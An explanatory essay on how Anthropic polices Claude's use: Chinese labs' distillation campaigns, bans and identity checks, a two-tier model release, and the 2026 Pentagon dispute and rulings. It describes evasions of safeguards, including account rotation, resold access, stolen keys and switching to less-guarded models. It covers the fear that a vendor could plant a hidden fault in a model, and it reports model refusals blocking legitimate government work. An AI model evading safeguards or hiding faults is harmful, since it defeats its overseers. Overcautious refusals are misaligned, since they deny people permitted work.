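DeepSeek had about half as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot did, but used it more than three times as intensively on the days Anthropic counted. Some of the companies' exchanges had other purposes, such as helping Alibaba's engineers build their own training systems. The report also accuses SenseTime of buying other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a service that resold access to American models through a shell company.

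Outsiders can't check these counts or the attributions, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying its rivals as copying. But it is the only party that can see the traffic, and it gives enough detail about dates, models and accounts for those rivals to dispute particular claims.

A mass ban can achieve little. Anthropic says that Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved its requests to a second set when Anthropic closed them. Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind a group of accounts so that it can act against all of them together. It counts about 12,000 accounts in the Chinese campaigns, not including Alibaba's second set, whose size it doesn't give. That is a tenth of a percent of the accounts it banned in the first half of 2026. The number of accounts banned is a poor measure of how much use the bans prevented, because one account in these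 campaigns could send thousands of requests.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from their own models. One of these customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably connected to the Chinese military, was analyzing surveillance footage to see whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. People whom Anthropic's restrictions were supposed to exclude were therefore using Claude without knowing it.

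Anthropic gives both a commercial and a safety reason for banning distillation. The safety concern is that the imitating model acquires the original's skills without its safeguards. In the company's experiments, distilled models could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied answers contained little about those subjects. If this is right, a laboratory can copy harmless coding answers and still end up with a more dangerous model. Anthropic hasn't published those experiments in the report, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

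On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The advisory backed complaints that the laboratories had been making for more than a year. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They are right that the technique is common, and it is not itself illegal. Anthropic also calls it legitimate, but the officials' defense doesn't cover the use of stolen credit cards and false identities.

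One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If those two people are right, even a perfectly enforced ban would slow these companies only somewhat.

Anthropic writes that the services people use to get around the regional bans have also created a market in recorded conversations, because some resellers save what their customers ask and sell it to laboratories. Lifting the regional bans would remove much of this market, but it would also let the laboratories question Claude directly. Anthropic would then know who they were, but it would have to rely on its rule against training rival models to stop them.

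### Customers who lose access

Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or about 230 a day. That is 0.4 percent of all bans, which is the lowest plausible error rate because someone banned by mistake may not appeal, or may appeal and lose.

A wrongful ban harms a business more than a person chatting at home. In a complaint titled *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, the staff of one company wrote that they had all lost access together and that their administrators could no longer see the bills. They wondered whether questions about fertilizer or satellites, both ordinary subjects in farming, had triggered the ban. Anthropic had not answered them when they wrote. Nobody has confirmed their account, and the ban may have had another cause. A customer who doesn't know which question caused a ban may start avoiding harmless ones. But Anthropic has a reason to keep its explanations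 vague, since precise ones would help people evade its classifiers.

Anthropic points out that when criminals use a company's stolen key, their activity appears to be the company's. If the provider cuts off the key at once, it also shuts down the company's products.

Anthropic's identity checks exclude people without a physical government photo ID, because it doesn't accept digital IDs, photocopies or temporary paper documents. Some users also worry about where their documents will end up, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the documents and that Persona must delete them after a set period. People who talk to Claude about an illness or an abusive partner may still not want any company to be able to link those conversations to their passport.

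Defenses against distillation also make Claude less useful for research. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes stolen transcripts less valuable to rival laboratories. Scientists who study how language models reason also get only the summary.

### One model at two levels of access

A provider can avoid some of these errors by deciding in advance who may ask dangerous questions. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 is open to the public and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

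An approval process makes sense because a request often looks the same whoever sends it. A hospital's security team and a criminal might both ask Claude to find a way into the hospital's network, and a classifier that reads only the request has to block both or allow both. An approval process can give the security team access, much as Microsoft reviews customers who want to identify people with its Face service.

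There is some evidence that the safeguards on the public version work. Anthropic's September report, which covers earlier models in the same families, found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's best public model, but gave up on Fable because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then continued the project with an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, and another American company's best model, because they judged both less well guarded.

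Other attackers also managed without the best models. A Russian espionage group used Claude against more than 20 organizations, including Ukrainian government bodies and drone makers. Everyone in the cyber cases that Anthropic describes used its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Strong safeguards on the top tier do little to prevent harm that people can already cause with lower-tier models.

Restricted models also attract thieves. One criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't released. It didn't reach the model, but it stole working keys from a company that tests AI models. Anthropic can vet an organization before approving it for Mythos, but then depends on that organization to protect its own keys, and each approval gives attackers another target.

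The approval process also favors established institutions. A hospital or a security company can describe its work on a form and point to its record. A student who has found a flaw in a widely used program, or an independent researcher who wants to test Anthropic's safeguards, has less to show and may not belong to an organization. They can use Fable, but its safeguards may block questions their work requires. GPT-3's early applicants also had to justify their requests, but they could expect the waiting list to end once OpenAI's safeguards improved. Anthropic's two tiers may last longer, because even better safeguards can't distinguish a defender from an attacker who types the same words.

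## Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude

The US military can retaliate when Anthropic restricts its use of Claude, whereas most people whose accounts Anthropic closes can do little except appeal. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the software would pick and attack targets without a person deciding. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions and accept "any lawful use". When the company refused, the government tried to cut it off from all federal work and from every company that does business with the military.

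### Two exclusions in a loose policy

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. That July the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

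Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its public one. By January 2026, it allowed the military to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy had always contained the two exclusions, and for a long time the Pentagon didn't treat them as a danger. While they were in force, the Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after an 18-month review.

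The disagreement began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Starting December 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

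### From negotiation to a federal ban

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 9 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services |
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept |
| February 26 | Amodei refuses in a public statement |
| February 27, 3:47 p.m. | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out |
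| About an hour later | Hegseth orders the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and forbids military contractors "any commercial activity with Anthropic" |
| Late that day | OpenAI announces its own agreement with the Pentagon |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives formal notice, and Michael emails Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here" |
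| March 5 | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and Washington, DC |

A supply chain risk designation removes a supplier from sensitive government systems. Rosen writes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the government had previously used such powers against vendors linked to foreign adversaries, such as China's Huawei, but never against an American company.

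At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it. Hegseth praised the model's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but he said other vendors had never raised them.

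Federal agencies began to comply with Trump's order the same day. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Among ordinary users, however, Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time, according to Liang (2026) in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*.

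Lin blocked the measures before her with a preliminary injunction on March 26. But Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review the second designation. On April 8 that court refused to suspend it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war.

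### Reliability, rights and a vendor's veto

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Language models make errors, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Unlike a bad summary, which an analyst can correct, a strike on the wrong people is irreversible. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing how "these particular models behave", not from second-guessing how it ran its operations. Developers do know a lot about their own models' faults, but this argument would weaken as models improve, and it leaves open who should decide when they are reliable enough.

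Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, an objection that applies even if the models make no errors. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records, far more than its staff could ever read, and a model could use them to assemble a profile of every person they mention. If that is legal, the agency could do it without breaking a promise to use Claude lawfully.

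The same problem affects weapons. The Pentagon's requirement to test autonomous weapons rigorously is an internal directive, not a statute, as Rosen points out, so the Pentagon could relax it without asking Congress. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon could loosen part of the limit on its own use. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which makes it harder to describe the company's position as a refusal to let the military do its job.

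The government's central argument is that military decisions belong to officials who answer to voters, and that a private company that can forbid a lawful operation has power over national defense without that accountability. Hegseth called this "veto power". The objection applies even if everyone at Anthropic means well and is right about a particular use.

Michael said in a court declaration that at a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two rules. This offered some flexibility, because without an exception the use would be forbidden outright, but a commander under attack might not have time to call. It is also unclear exactly what the terms cover. A system that automatically shoots down incoming aircraft could count as lethal autonomous warfare, and a commander would want to know that before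 relying on it.

One such doubt arose during a real operation, when an Anthropic executive questioned a software vendor about the military's use of Claude in it. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about ethics, law or reliability. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and nobody has shown that the company tried to stop it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) still argues that courts should give more weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

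This is a good reason to buy from another company, but it does little to justify Hegseth's order to contractors, which would have barred an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude for its payroll. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorized that order.

### What Anthropic could see or stop

Michael set out the official reasons for the designation in a four-page memo dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its lines. Anthropic answered with sworn statements about how the system works, and the government offered no evidence against them. The Pentagon's version differs a good deal from the one the public uses:

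| | Public Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Limits trained into the model | Yes | Some |
| Monitoring | Can detect harmful use in real time and sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Anthropic's view of requests | Can investigate flagged conversations | None |
| Anthropic's power to cut off use | Can close the account | Can't access, alter or shut down the installed model |
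| The two exclusions | Part of a longer list of rules | Contract terms only |

Anthropic can't change a Claude model once the Pentagon has installed it. It has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before deciding whether to replace the old one.

After Anthropic explained this, the government changed its argument. On March 17 Michael had told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers then wrote that the Pentagon was worried Anthropic might secretly build a fault into a future model, and that real-time access was not its "true concern".

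Testing can't completely rule that out, because testers can try only a small share of possible requests and might miss a fault that appears in rare circumstances. At a July hearing, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But this is true of every company's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals. The Pentagon also didn't show that its existing tests were inadequate.

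These findings also mean that Anthropic had almost no way to enforce its two exclusions. If an officer had used Claude to track Americans, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from a contractor, a leak or the press. It could then have complained, sued or declined to supply the next model. Its position was much like that of Stability AI, whose users run Stable Diffusion on their own computers. No breach of either exclusion has come to light, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because Anthropic couldn't check.

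Anthropic controls what it trains into a model before delivery. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the public version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The refusals weren't aimed at the government, but they show that a safeguard can block legitimate official work without anyone at Anthropic intending it.

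### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The timing supported this finding, since Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. Michael's memo supported it too, since he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". His friendly email of March 4 was also hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage the military.

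The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin didn't accept this, because the exclusions had been in place for two years and the record did not mention a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. Lin reasoned that, if so, the company could not have escaped punishment even by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

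She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before acting, and that Hegseth had skipped required steps. By law, he had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he named none in his letters.

The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. Lin objected to the further punishment: the permanent government-wide ban, the order to contractors and the official security-risk label.

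### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

A month later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Both judges had suggested at the May hearing that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor might be reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

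| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, add unwanted functions maliciously or "otherwise subvert" it | Also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Government actions under review | The designation, the federal ban and the order to contractors | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
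| Reason for those actions | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Too late | Prompt enough |

The wording of the two laws partly explains the difference. Lin read the older law as a defense against covert attacks, so a company that openly insists on its terms falls outside it. The 2018 law doesn't mention an adversary, and a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks could be said to "manipulate" how it functions. The 2018 law also lets an agency delay notice when it faces an urgent threat.

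The courts also considered different kinds of control. Lin focused on the installed model, which Anthropic can't alter. The majority emphasized the limits Anthropic trains into Claude before installation and noted that these had kept the model from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

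Both concerns can be valid at once, because a model that nobody can switch off remotely can still refuse a request. But the two contract terms had little to do with such refusals, since Anthropic could have deleted both and delivered the same model with the same training. Other companies' models refuse requests too, so the majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier the Pentagon comes to distrust.

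The two courts disagreed about motive. The majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. Refusing a contract is different from criticizing the government, and a customer may react to the refusal. But Lin's reading fits the evidence better, because Michael's memo cited the company's conduct in the press as a reason.

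Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she argued Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That was the majority's view, so the summary is probably missing the word "not". If so, she disagreed about the reach of the law as well as the government's motives.

Both rulings can remain in effect for now. The Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its unrelated business with those contractors. Contractors may be more cautious than the law requires. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

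### The October petition

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company says the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Lin's. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

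Anthropic's best legal argument is probably about the purpose of the 2018 law. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it meant. If "manipulate" covers any safeguard that a supplier openly builds into its product, the law applies to far more than spies and saboteurs.

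The court had apparently not decided on the petition by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and a rehearing wouldn't guarantee that Anthropic wins.

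### OpenAI's lawful-use clause

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted the lawful-use clause but negotiated safeguards. According to Rosen, these reportedly include restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and a ban on directing fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had refused to accept much the same two limits from Anthropic. OpenAI would also reportedly run its models only in the cloud and place engineers with security clearances inside the Pentagon.

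The contract is not public, so it is unclear whether the safeguards or the lawful-use clause would prevail if a lawful use breached a safeguard. If the safeguards only restate existing law, they add little, and the Pentagon could loosen some of them by changing its own directives. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was not a neutral judge, because the competitor had just replaced his company.

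OpenAI may nevertheless be better able to notice a breach. An engineer working beside military users could learn what they are doing with a model, whereas Anthropic could see nothing after installation. A cloud deployment might also let OpenAI keep its safeguards running. It is less clear whether the company could act on what its engineers saw, because they would be bound by secrecy rules and OpenAI has seen what happened to the last supplier that refused.

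The agreement gave the Pentagon another leading model to use, so Anthropic's refusal did it much less harm. Claude was still valuable to the government, though. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Anthropic's bargaining power therefore came more from the quality of its models than from its contract.

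Some other developers have avoided this conflict. Meta exempted American defense agencies from the military ban in its Llama policy, and the companies that paused face recognition sales to police in 2020 gave up little business, as far as is publicly known.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft enforced a limit against a military customer in 2025. That August the Guardian, working with two Israeli news outlets, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by huge numbers of ordinary Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company hired outside lawyers to investigate.

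On September 25, 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that Israel's defense ministry was using but kept its other business with the ministry, including cybersecurity work.

Microsoft owned the servers but had not found the breach itself. Smith said the investigators had looked at Microsoft's business records and not at the customer's files, which the company had promised to keep private. He thanked the Guardian for information that Microsoft couldn't have obtained on its own. A cloud provider that reads its customers' files would lose most of those customers, so Microsoft will probably continue to depend on journalists and whistleblowers to find this kind of misuse.

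Once Microsoft knew about the surveillance, it could switch services off, which Anthropic could not have done at the Pentagon. That didn't necessarily end the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's European data center within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Israel's defense ministry could take its recordings elsewhere, but it had no power to stop Microsoft's other customers from dealing with the company, which is what Hegseth tried to do to Anthropic.
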